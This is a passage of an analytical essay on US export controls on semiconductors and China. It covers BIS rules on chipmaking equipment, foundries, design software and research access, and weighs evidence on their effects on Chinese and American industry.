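Exporters have to know what happens inside a fab in China to comply with the controls, but the owner can change this and has reason to hide it. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised exporters to get a statement from the customer about how it would use the goods, and to weigh any other information they had. If a distributor was buying for stock and had no customer yet, the exporter could ask it to promise in writing either to name the buyer later or to check the fab and apply for any licence itself. Much of this depends on the buyer's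 word, and American officials can inspect a Chinese site only with Beijing's agreement.

BIS staff told companies in October 2022 that a "facility" meant the building where the restricted production took place. A chipmaker could therefore run a 7-nanometre line in one building, order tools for a 28-nanometre line next door and move some of them to the 7-nanometre line. That would break the rules, but the American supplier might never find out.

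BIS expected few licence applications under the equipment controls. In the 2022 preamble, it estimated 50 extra applications a year for the new equipment entry, 25 for the controls on fabs and toolmaking, and five for the restriction on work by US citizens and companies. It expected 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips and computing goods. These estimates are rough, and agencies make them to comply with a paperwork law. But Chinese fabs were buying billions of dollars' worth of American equipment a year, so the figure of 25 makes most sense if officials expected exporters facing a presumption of denial to give up the business. In that case, the fab control was close to a ban.

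The licence requirement for US citizens and companies, which reaches even machines with no American content, varies with what the American knows:

- If the fab makes chips beyond the lines, the American needs a licence to ship, arrange the shipment of or service any item that would assist production there.
- If the American cannot find out what the fab makes, the requirement applies only to items with certain technical parameters.
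- If the item is equipment as advanced as that in entry 3B090, the requirement applies whatever the fab makes.

As with sales to fabs, the way BIS reviews an application depends on who owns the fab.

This measure took effect fastest, because chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and spare parts, and the makers' own engineers often do the work on site. Within a week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American toolmakers were pulling their staff out of YMTC. New limits on sales would only have kept YMTC from expanding, but losing the engineers threatened machines it had already bought. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of merely freezing Chinese capability.

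### More machines, then memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the equipment controls in October 2023. By its own later summary, it added more machines essential to advanced-node production and required licences for mainland China, Macau and all other destinations under a US arms embargo. It gave the purpose as "restricting the PRC's military modernization efforts" and reducing China's capacity to violate human rights. In practice BIS was closing gaps. Chinese fabs could still buy capable machines that the 2022 entry did not describe, and buyers in other embargoed countries could have passed machines on to China. BIS did not raise the technical thresholds, although the leading foreign fabs had advanced by a generation, which was consistent with Estevez's earlier promise to keep them fixed.

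In December 2024 BIS announced a more ambitious rule, with controls on 24 more types of machine, and added 140 names to the Entity List. It wrote that China was responding to the existing restrictions by supporting research, building up alternative suppliers and funding its own toolmakers. BIS said the aim was "to impair the capability to produce" advanced-node chips. It also described the controls on machines as central to countering China's effort to expand its "production capacity". That phrase concerns the quantity of chips China can make, whereas in 2022 BIS had objected to China having the ability at all. By late 2024 SMIC had been supplying 7-nanometre-class processors for Huawei's phones for more than a year, so at that node officials could probably hope only to limit quantity.

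The new control on high-bandwidth memory fits this reading well. High-bandwidth memory consists of DRAM chips stacked and wired together vertically, placed beside a processor. AI chips need it because they otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. A Chinese company could have plenty of processors from SMIC and still be unable to finish its AI chips for lack of memory, so this control limits output without directly restricting Chinese fabs. BIS justified the control by saying that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory, and that they could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

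BIS also extended US jurisdiction to more machines made abroad. One of the new foreign direct product rules covers equipment containing an essential component, such as a chip, that could not have been made without US technology, software or tools. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, and nearly every chip depends on an American tool. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt, so the rule mattered most for factories elsewhere, including those that American toolmakers run in South-East Asia.

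BIS added organisations to the Entity List partly because controls on individual fabs are hard to enforce. Companies had asked it to publish the names of advanced fabs so that they did not have to investigate each customer, and BIS agreed that this would make the controls easier to obey. It said it had chosen some organisations to impair their "current or potential" work on advanced-node chips, and others to impair their ability to make equipment. Including potential work lets BIS act against a company for what it may do later, whereas a control based only on technical thresholds would not apply until a fab had crossed one.

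In the preamble, BIS also treated Chinese self-sufficiency as part of the threat. It wrote that Beijing wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry, and that this would harm the technology leadership of the United States and its allies and help China build a world-class military by 2049. An official pursuing only the military-use aim could accept this argument if he believed the Chinese armed forces would benefit from anything the industry learned. But by that reasoning almost any progress by a Chinese toolmaker is a military matter, and there is little practical difference between the military-use aim and the widest-lead aim.

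### Chinese designs in foreign fabs

A Chinese company that cannot get chips made at SMIC may try to have them made abroad. The 2022 rules already barred foreign fabs from making restricted AI chips for Chinese customers without a licence. Their weakness was that a foundry, a fab that makes other companies' designs, often cannot tell what it is making.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry may not know whether a chip it makes will exceed the performance limit. The customer may misstate the chip's speed, and its contract may forbid the foundry to study the design. Even if the foundry has the design, it may struggle to calculate the chip's performance. The customer can also order a modest piece of silicon, called a die, and have a separate packaging company combine it with others into a powerful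 processor. In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but by 2025 it had found that smaller chips could also exceed the limit.

BIS wrote that the danger was "not hypothetical". In October 2024, TechInsights had found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, and TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese design company through which the order had apparently come. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organisations in January 2025, alongside the new rule.

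The solution was to reverse the burden of proof. Since that rule, BIS has presumed that any logic die made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry could escape the presumption in three ways:

- A designer that BIS had approved, or one that qualified as "authorised", had designed the chip.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself and confirmed that it had few enough transistors.
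- A packaging company on BIS's approved list did so instead.

BIS chose these tests because outsiders can check them. A foundry knows its own node, and it can learn the transistor count from the packager. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* puts the basic limit for approved packagers at 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

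These rising limits only determine when a foundry can stop asking questions. Unlike the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, they leave the performance limit on the chips themselves unchanged. Ordinary processors gain transistors every year, so a fixed count would soon have caught chips for phones and laptops. Officials who wanted to hinder every Chinese-linked customer would have had little reason to plan for this, so the schedule suggests that BIS wanted only to catch disguised AI chips here and let everything else through.

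Enforcement was then uncertain for well over a year. BIS had attached the presumption to a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, so its decision in May 2025 not to enforce that rule put the presumption in doubt. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that its announcement had left it unclear whether a foundry such as TSMC still had to make these checks for unapproved designers outside China. He said that such exports had let Huawei get millions of dies, and asked BIS to state that the foundry rule still applied. BIS continued to administer the foundry rule. Under the 2025 text, designers from Taiwan and certain friendly countries counted as authorised until 13 April 2026 without having to apply. BIS (2026) moved that date to 31 December.

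In its rule of 19 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew the worldwide requirement, kept the presumption and closed two of the three ways out for designers in many countries. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean electronics newspaper, the foundry's own check and the approved packager's check no longer help a designer if it or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer can use only the route through approved or authorised status. None of the last five countries belongs to the groups whose designers the 2025 rule treated as authorised, so a Malaysian start-up with a 7-nanometre chip will probably have to apply to BIS for approval.

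이 explains the change as a response to a scheme in which a Chinese investor sets up a front company in South-East Asia, splits an AI chip into dies that each fall below the transistor limit and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a broader reason, that the amendment would provide "critical oversight over companies headquartered in certain countries" that use advanced fabs elsewhere. BIS will therefore also see the plans of honest designers, and the change burdens them and their suppliers. According to 이, small design companies without approved status were the main users of the closed routes, and six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

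The foundry rules are the clearest case of BIS closing a gap. They add nothing to the list of items Chinese companies are barred from having. They are also evidence against a single plan to keep China as far behind as possible, because an administration with such a plan would be unlikely to have left foundries in doubt for eighteen months about the rule that kept Huawei out of TSMC.

### Why older chips stayed on sale

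Chinese fabs that make only older chips can still buy most foreign machines. In December 2024, BIS said it had calibrated the controls to affect advanced-node production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains". Carmakers and appliance makers around the world use older chips, and a growing share of those chips comes from Chinese fabs.

The focus on advanced chips does not fit well with the simplest military aim, denying components to the Chinese arms industry. Most weapons run on older chips, and Sullivan himself had pointed to Russia's use of dishwasher parts in military equipment. If that had been BIS's main aim, older chips would have been an obvious target. BIS could reply that China already made older chips in quantity and could buy the rest almost anywhere, so a ban would have hurt American toolmakers without keeping the chips from China's military. On that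 account, the controls are meant to limit computing power for AI, simulation and surveillance, for which older chips are a poor substitute.

Toolmakers also had a great deal to lose from wider controls, because much of the equipment they sold to Chinese buyers was for older nodes. Another interpretation is that the United States left these tools available to keep Chinese fabs dependent on foreign suppliers. Fabs that can buy proven foreign machines for 28-nanometre production have less reason to take a chance on Chinese ones, and BIS has separately tried to deprive Chinese toolmakers of parts. No official gave this reason in 2022 or 2024, and commercial caution explains the choice just as well.

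Critics think the exemption was a mistake. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington advocacy group, argues that Beijing wants to dominate the world market for these ordinary chips, and that this threatens every federal agency because they all depend on them (FDD, 2026). So far Washington has responded with measures other than equipment controls. In December 2024 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Chinese older-node chips that could lead to tariffs. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) describes a proposal to carry out a ban, ordered by Congress in 2022, on federal agencies buying products that contain chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT, the main Chinese DRAM maker. Tariffs and purchasing bans protect American buyers from dependence on Chinese older-node chips but do little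 to stop Chinese fabs from making them, which is what officials have tried to do with advanced chips.

The two policies conflict because SMIC, YMTC and CXMT make both ordinary and advanced chips. Sales of ordinary chips pay for engineers and research, and both kinds may be made on much the same machines. Someone who wants the United States to have the widest possible lead would see the exemption as a subsidy for the companies that BIS is trying to hold back.

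### Stopped, slowed or spurred

The best argument that the controls stopped something concerns extreme ultraviolet lithography. Extreme ultraviolet machines print with light of 13.5 nanometres, while the older machines in Chinese fabs use light of 193 nanometres. A fab with only the older machines can still make very fine features by splitting one pattern into several and printing and etching each in turn, as TSMC did for its first 7-nanometre chips. But each extra pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the others, so costs rise and more chips fail. Both problems grow steeply below 7 nanometres. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, TSMC went from 5-nanometre to 2-nanometre production, while SMIC improved but stayed in the 7-nanometre class. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor,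 which SMIC built on a process called N+3. That process packs components more densely than its predecessors, but Lee still places it in the 7-nanometre class and finds the processor much less efficient than foreign chips.

The Dutch government is largely responsible for China's lack of extreme ultraviolet machines, since it had never allowed ASML to ship them there, even before October 2022. The American controls did not keep SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips, which it already had in the summer of 2022. Huawei put SMIC's version in a best-selling phone in August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting Beijing. Export controls have therefore, at most, kept China from moving beyond 7 nanometres so far.

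There is more evidence that the controls slowed China down, mainly by limiting how many chips it could make. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that about 40% of Huawei's Ascend AI chips were usable, up from about 20% a year earlier. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 such chips in 2025, and that he expected most or all of them to stay in China. Other estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C processors in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 of that model alone in 2025.

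These numbers are hard to compare, partly because each 910C contains two dies, and they do not measure Chinese fabrication alone. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei. That would be enough for up to a million 910Cs, if Huawei could get the memory. So some of the chips that seem to show SMIC overcoming the equipment controls came from Taiwan. Those chips show that the foundry controls failed for a time, which calls for a different remedy than a failure of the equipment controls.

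The evidence from 2026 still points to a shortage of capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited output at the 7-nanometre class is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than the quality of Chinese designs. A limit on volume should produce roughly this result. But Chinese demand for AI chips has also soared, so SMIC might have fallen short even with free access to American machines.

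Chinese state media argue that the controls spurred the industry. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its net profit rose 123.4% from a year earlier. Customers in China accounted for 90.8% of sales. The article quotes industry observers who think the switch to domestic chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. But SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the strong quarter to demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Fabs generally make such chips on older processes, which BIS had chosen not to restrict, so the record quarter is little evidence of how SMIC is doing at the advanced nodes.

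CXMT's progress is better evidence, because one of the three lines BIS drew is for DRAM. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that the company began mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM process in September 2026, with two fast, low-power 24-gigabit chips. Chips of that kind almost certainly lie beyond the 18-nanometre line, which means a Chinese company crossed it after BIS drew it. Ma also reports that Huawei has brought forward its next Ascend processor, the 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, but that is a plan, and Huawei still needs a manufacturer for the chips.

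Chinese toolmakers have probably gained most. Before the controls, Chinese fabs had good reason to prefer proven foreign machines, and domestic suppliers could not improve without customers. Naura, the largest domestic supplier, increased its revenue by about a third in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. That month it also reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The official target for making them was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

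It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. BIS itself notes that Chinese leaders had pursued an independent chip industry for decades, and Beijing was funding it heavily long before 2022. State funding would have continued without the controls. The fabs did change their behaviour, because they could no longer count on foreign suppliers and so had their own reason to buy Chinese equipment. I expect this effect to be strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese firms were already competent, and weakest in lithography.

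American officials have mostly judged the results by quantity. In September 2023, a few weeks after Huawei released its phone, Raimondo told a House committee that she had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". Kessler also gave a production figure, though he warned against a false sense of security. A few thousand good processors would be enough for a lot of weapons design or military simulation, so an official with a strict military-use aim would have worried as soon as SMIC could make them at all. The difference between 200,000 chips and 600,000 matters more to someone who wants to limit how many large AI models China can train and run. BIS argued in January 2025 that such models themselves have military value, because they can improve weapons design and speed up command decisions. An official who accepts that argument can hold the military-use aim and still care about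 volume. If officials don't accept it, their interest in volume is evidence for the widest-lead aim, at least in AI.

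## What are the controls meant to do to research and development?

Limits on research affect which chips Chinese companies will be able to make in ten years, while limits on fabs affect what they can make today. Officials usually combine two goals for research, slowing chip research in China and keeping American research ahead. A rule that serves one goal can damage the other, because American companies pay for research partly from sales to China and employ many Chinese engineers to do it.

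The case for slowing Chinese research, like the case for restricting fabs, rests on China's policy of military-civil fusion. In its December 2024 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that this policy is meant to make civilian innovations strengthen the military as well. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose 2022) quotes Sullivan making a broader case in October 2022, that strategic competitors should not be able to "exploit American and allied technologies" to undermine security. Taken at face value, either argument would justify controls on almost any Chinese chip laboratory. BIS wrote narrower rules, and what it left out is evidence of its priorities.

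### Where development ends and production begins

BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines "development" as every stage before serial production, including design research, prototypes and "pilot production schemes", and "production" as all the stages of making the product, from product engineering to testing and quality assurance. The same definitions apply to missile parts and memory chips.

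The end-use rule for fabs covers both development and production. A fab develops a new process on the same kinds of machines that it later uses for manufacturing, often in the same cleanroom. If the rule covered only production, a fab could order an etcher for research and then use it to process customers' wafers.

Because section 744.23 depends on what is produced in the building where an item is going, different research sites get different treatment:

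- **A commercial fab making 7-nanometre chips.** The exporter needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR, whether the fab wants it for manufacturing or for research.
- **A research line in the same building.** The exporter needs a licence here too, even if the researchers work only on older chips.
- **A research fab in its own building, making few wafers.** The Bureau of Industry and Security said in October 2023 that it meant to cover such fabs, and it reworded the rule partly to reach them.
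- **A laboratory or design office that only develops.** The exporter needs no licence under this part of the rule.

It is less clear how the controls treat pilot lines. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) confirm that a research fab can count as a "facility" even if it does no volume manufacturing. But a company pointed out that the definition counts prototypes and pilot production as development, and asked about a research site that made only prototypes, did not sell them and could not manufacture in series. BIS did not answer the question, and invited the company to send more details and ask for an advisory opinion.

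BIS exempted sites that only do development work because it did not want to restrict offices that design consumer products, such as phone chips for manufacture outside China. A rule meant to hold back Chinese chip research in general would have covered these sites first. The exemption is limited, however, because exporters still need a licence to send the most capable machines to any Chinese buyer, and many research institutes are on the Entity List. A Chinese laboratory that is not on the list can buy ordinary tools and do plenty of useful science with them, but it would struggle to develop a 3-nanometre process. In 2023 BIS provided for case-by-case review of licence applications even for the controlled machines, with no presumption of denial, where no end-use rule applied.

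### Research on chipmaking machines

BIS was much stricter about Chinese research on chipmaking machines. Its restrictions on Chinese toolmakers cover development as well as production, so an exporter needs a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List that will help a Chinese firm design an etcher, even one for car chips.

Several companies objected in their comments on the 2022 rule. One argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could let Chinese firms develop tools for older chips without weakening its limits on advanced ones. BIS refused, saying that the "overarching purpose" of this control was to inhibit China from developing its own equipment, because that equipment would make the controls on fabs obsolete. A Chinese firm that learns to make a good etcher for older chips has learned much of what it needs to make one for newer chips.

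BIS narrowed the rule in other ways. It dropped everyday EAR99 goods, which the 2022 version had covered, and excluded spare parts for finished machines and masks, the patterned plates used in lithography. It also issued a temporary general licence, originally due to expire at the end of 2025, so that toolmakers from the United States and friendly countries could keep having simpler parts made in China while they looked for other suppliers. An American toolmaker could therefore send controlled items to a workshop in Suzhou to have its own parts made, but an exporter would need an ordinary licence to send them there for similar parts ordered by a Chinese toolmaker.

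The controls depend on who directs the work, because whoever directs it learns to design the equipment. In the 2023 FAQs, BIS treated even an upgrade to a machine already installed in a Chinese fab as "development", but allowed it under the general licence when a US or allied toolmaker directed the work. The rule does try to hold back a branch of Chinese research. BIS says it exists to protect the controls on fabs, so anyone who accepts that those controls have a military purpose can accept that this rule has one too. But the rule would look much the same if officials simply wanted American toolmakers to stay ahead.

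### Design software

Engineers cannot draw a chip with billions of transistors by hand. They describe in code what the circuit should do, and electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software turns that description, in stages, into the geometric patterns that a fab prints. The software also checks that signals arrive on time and the chip does not use too much power. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens's design software arm, all based in the United States, supply most of this software.

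BIS first controlled this software for the newest chips two months before the October 2022 rule. Its *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) required licences for ECAD software "specially designed" for transistors whose gate surrounds the channel, which fabs need at 3 nanometres and below. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed to this in December 2021. The control therefore applied to many destinations besides China. In BIS's announcement, Kendler said the purpose was to protect the technology from "nefarious end use".

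No Chinese fab could make such transistors in 2022, so the control mostly affected designs for foreign fabs and preparations for the future. It was also hard to apply because companies sell ECAD software in modules, most of which work for many kinds of transistor. BIS admitted that it could be difficult to tell whether a product was specially designed for the new kind, and it asked the public which features mattered. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics responded by asking BIS to confirm that certain software was not covered.

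In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control that depends on how software is used instead of on its features. It covers all ECAD software and technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software, which simulates how a transistor will behave and how each manufacturing step will shape it. Process engineers use TCAD to test ideas before spending money on wafers. Under the rule as written, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the customer will use the software to design an advanced-node chip that a fab will produce in China.

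Under that rule, a Chinese company could license American software to design a 5-nanometre phone processor for TSMC to make, but the software supplier would need a licence if SMIC were to make a similar chip. BIS was therefore targeting Chinese fabs rather than chip design itself. The rule also suits the aim of keeping China dependent, since it gives Chinese designers a reason to keep using American software and Taiwanese factories, though BIS did not cite this as a reason. At the same time, BIS put Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier of design software, on the Entity List, which fits its approach to Chinese toolmakers. In May 2025 BIS went further for a few weeks by sending letters to the main software companies.

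### Sharing knowledge with foreign nationals

Berkeley Lab tells its staff that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

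BIS could have used the deemed export rule in October 2022 to keep Chinese nationals out of much American chip research, but it chose not to. According to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), the new regional stability controls did not apply to deemed exports, so employers needed licences under the new entries only for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. In October 2023 BIS asked companies what would happen if it ended this exclusion. It also asked about the role of foreign employees in "obtaining and maintaining U.S. technology leadership", which suggests that it expected the change to do harm. If Chinese engineers help keep American firms ahead, keeping them out of research would weaken the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

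In September 2024 BIS made an exception for gate-all-around technology, the know-how for developing or producing the transistors covered by the 2022 software rule. Berkeley Lab explains that an employer now needs a licence to share this technology with a newly hired Chinese national, but that staff already employed on 6 September 2024 could keep their access under a general licence with annual reports. The same rule extended the exclusion for deemed exports to some technology for etching machines, to avoid disrupting research. BIS was thus willing to restrict new hires' access to the most advanced transistor work but not to break up existing teams.

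Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, scientific results are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental even if no journal accepts it. A company that sponsors the work may check a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, but the exclusion no longer applies if the company can forbid publication.

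The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled technology used to produce them. The Reagan administration set out the principle in 1985, during an earlier argument about Soviet access to American laboratories. Keeping it in 2022 was therefore the default choice, so it is only weak evidence that officials had weighed Chinese access to basic science and decided that it was harmless.

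### A paper, a visiting engineer and a prototype

Suppose researchers at an American university are studying gate-all-around transistors, and a toolmaker has lent them an experimental etching machine and some confidential documents. They are writing a paper with colleagues at a university in China. An engineer from that university, a Chinese citizen, arrives in 2026 for a year's visit, and her department in China wants one of the machines.

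The paper needs no licence, provided its authors are free to publish it. This is true even if the Chinese university is on the Entity List because, as BIS has advised, collaboration limited to fundamental research is not subject to the list's licence requirements. But the Americans could not send the toolmaker's confidential process settings to their co-authors as background. Those settings did not result from the research, so the normal licence rules apply to them.

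The engineer needs no licence to work on the results, but the university would need one to show her some kinds of technology. It can show her the toolmaker's confidential drawings of the etcher without applying to BIS if they fall within the exclusion for deemed exports. It would need a licence to show her a company's unpublished method of making gate-all-around transistors, because she arrived after the September 2024 cut-off. The exclusion does not apply if the university emails her the etcher drawings once she is back in China, because that is an ordinary export.

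The prototype probably needs a licence. BIS has no general exemption for experimental machines, so the answer depends on what the etcher can do. If it meets the advanced specifications, the toolmaker needs a licence to send it to any Chinese university. If it is simpler, the answer depends on its use. Teaching students to etch wafers in a laboratory that produces no chips would not trigger the end-use rules, but taking the machine apart to help design a Chinese one would. The toolmaker would also have to check the Entity List.

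BIS controls chipmaking machines closely, unpublished know-how selectively, and published science not at all. This fits a policy of denying Chinese fabs the means to manufacture much better than a policy of stopping Chinese scientists from learning. It also reflects what officials can enforce, since they can stop a machine at the border but cannot take back knowledge from an engineer who has gone home.

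### Chinese research since the controls

BIS targets research institutions by name. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, counted 732 Chinese organisations on three BIS lists, of which 235 were universities and other institutions. One of the lists covers organisations whose honesty about end use BIS could not verify, so the total is not a count of military laboratories.

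Chinese researchers have continued to publish a great deal. In March 2025 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory published a survey of about 475,000 articles on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. Researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to 34% of them and researchers at American institutions to 15%. Among the most cited tenth of articles, the Chinese share was 50% and the American share 22%. Chinese applicants also filed 46,591 semiconductor patent applications in the year to March 2024, 42% more than a year earlier, according to the law firm Mathys & Squire.

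These figures rule out a collapse in Chinese chip research, but they are a poor test of whether the controls slowed it. Only about a year of the survey falls after October 2022, and the research for many articles published that year must have begun before the controls. No comparison group shows what Chinese scientists would have done without them. Much published work also concerns new materials and devices that a university can build with modest equipment. Patent counts depend on subsidies and company targets as well as on inventions, and Chinese firms that expected to lose foreign suppliers had a new reason to file.

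If Chinese authors write half of the most cited chip papers, American secrecy about basic science would keep little from them and would hurt American scientists considerably. China is weaker at turning results into reliable production, which takes machines, suppliers and years of manufacturing experience, and BIS put its strictest controls at that stage.

### Lost sales and lost research

American chip companies spend about 18% of their sales on research, one of the highest shares in any industry. Most of this spending is a fixed cost, which is the basis of their argument against broad controls. A toolmaker needs about the same number of engineers to develop its next etcher whether it sells 500 or 800 of the current model. If it loses its Chinese customers, it has to cut research or accept lower profits, and after a few generations it may fall behind a Japanese or Dutch rival that still sells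 to them.

One company commented to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the limits on equipment parts would raise costs for Western toolmakers without "a substantial strategic benefit". The bureau replied that it regulated only the most advanced and important technologies, to avoid interfering with trade more than security required.

Others reply that the lead is worth more than the sales. A machine sold to a Chinese fab brings in revenue once, but it may help that fab for fifteen years. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work by Clayton and co-authors, who argue that a dominant country can gain from such restrictions even if its own firms lose some value. They also cite a calibrated model by Liu and co-authors in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise American welfare, once the model includes the technology that passes to the buyer. These models show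 that the reply is coherent, but whether it is right depends on how much the buyer learns from a sale and how soon a foreign supplier takes the order, both of which economists have to estimate.

Industry-side estimates of the losses are large. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group projected that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cut American chip companies' revenue by 37% and their world market share by 18 percentage points. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2025 that full decoupling would cost American firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%.

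Both calculations describe a ban on all sales, which no administration has imposed. The research estimate is also close to an assumption, because $14 billion is about 18% of $77 billion, and 18% is the share of sales that companies ordinarily spend on research. A company can protect its research budget by cutting dividends, share buybacks or non-research staff instead. The estimates give a plausible upper limit on the first-year damage to research, but they are little evidence of what the actual controls have done.

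Crosignani and colleagues have the best design for measuring how the controls affect American suppliers. They used a database of commercial relationships to identify American firms that sold to Chinese organisations before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them, and compared these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry over the same period. The affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended, but they also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

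American suppliers' share prices fell by an abnormal 2.5% after the listings, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks tightened lending to them. The listed Chinese firms found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

The comparison makes it fairly safe to conclude that the listings caused these losses. But the main results cover sales, jobs and market value, which don't measure research. Affected firms did not significantly reduce capital spending, which the study interprets as a sign that the controls had not changed their long-term investment opportunities much. The study also covers listings of particular customers, in many industries and mostly before October 2022, so it doesn't test the country-wide chip controls.

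A CSIS study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), looked directly at about thirty leading chip firms and found no harm to their innovation. But thirty firms are too few to reveal a modest effect, and because companies plan research years ahead, some effects may not have appeared yet. The study also covers a period in which demand for AI chips rose enormously. Nvidia increased its research spending from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025, while BIS was tightening the limits on its sales to China, but it might have spent still more without those limits.

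The two results are compatible because a supplier can lose customers, value and staff and still protect its research budget, at least for a few years. Toolmakers have not yet faced what worries them most, because their Chinese sales rose steeply after 2022. I think the evidence shows that the controls have cost American firms significant sums but have not so far visibly damaged American chip research. The industry's warning about later generations remains untested.

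### The research money in the CHIPS Act

If controls reduce the private money available for research, a government can replace it with public money. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed two months before the October rule, provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for a research programme under the Commerce Department. Berkeley Lab told its researchers that the October rule was aligned with the Act's aim of restoring American leadership in chip research. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that controls may need to come with policies that create demand at home for the restricted products.

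Most of the research money was meant for facilities that companies could not easily afford alone. The largest project, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, was meant to let universities and start-ups test their designs and processes on advanced equipment. Other parts of the programme covered packaging, measurement and computer models of factories. The Act's scientific half authorised large funding increases for research agencies, but Congress has to appropriate that money separately each year and has provided much less than it authorised.

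Congress attached conditions to factory grants that apply where export controls might not. For ten years, a company that accepts a grant may not materially expand advanced chip production in China. Under the Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023, this means an increase of more than 5% at an existing site, or 10% for older chips. The company also may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. If it breaks these conditions, the department can reclaim the whole grant.

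The condition on joint research can rule out a project that would not have needed a licence from BIS. But its purpose is narrower than that of the export controls, because it binds only companies that have taken public money and concerns what that money might indirectly support. It shows that Congress, at least, saw protecting American research and limiting Chinese research as parts of one policy.

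The Trump administration kept most of the controls but took the research programme apart. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration had agreed to give up to $6.3 billion to Natcast, the non-profit set up to run the technology centre. In August Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, declared the arrangement unlawful, took back $7.4 billion in funding and put the department's own standards agency in charge. In December the department announced a plan to spend up to $150 million of the research money on shares in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

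The administration may still have been pursuing American leadership. A stake in a lithography company is one way to do that, and Lutnick objected to how his predecessors had set up Natcast. But universities and small firms lost the shared facilities they had been promised, or at least had to wait for them. The administration also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, by more than half for the 2026 fiscal year. In January 2026 Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion, only slightly less than the year before.

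## What do the changing limits on AI chips say about their purpose?

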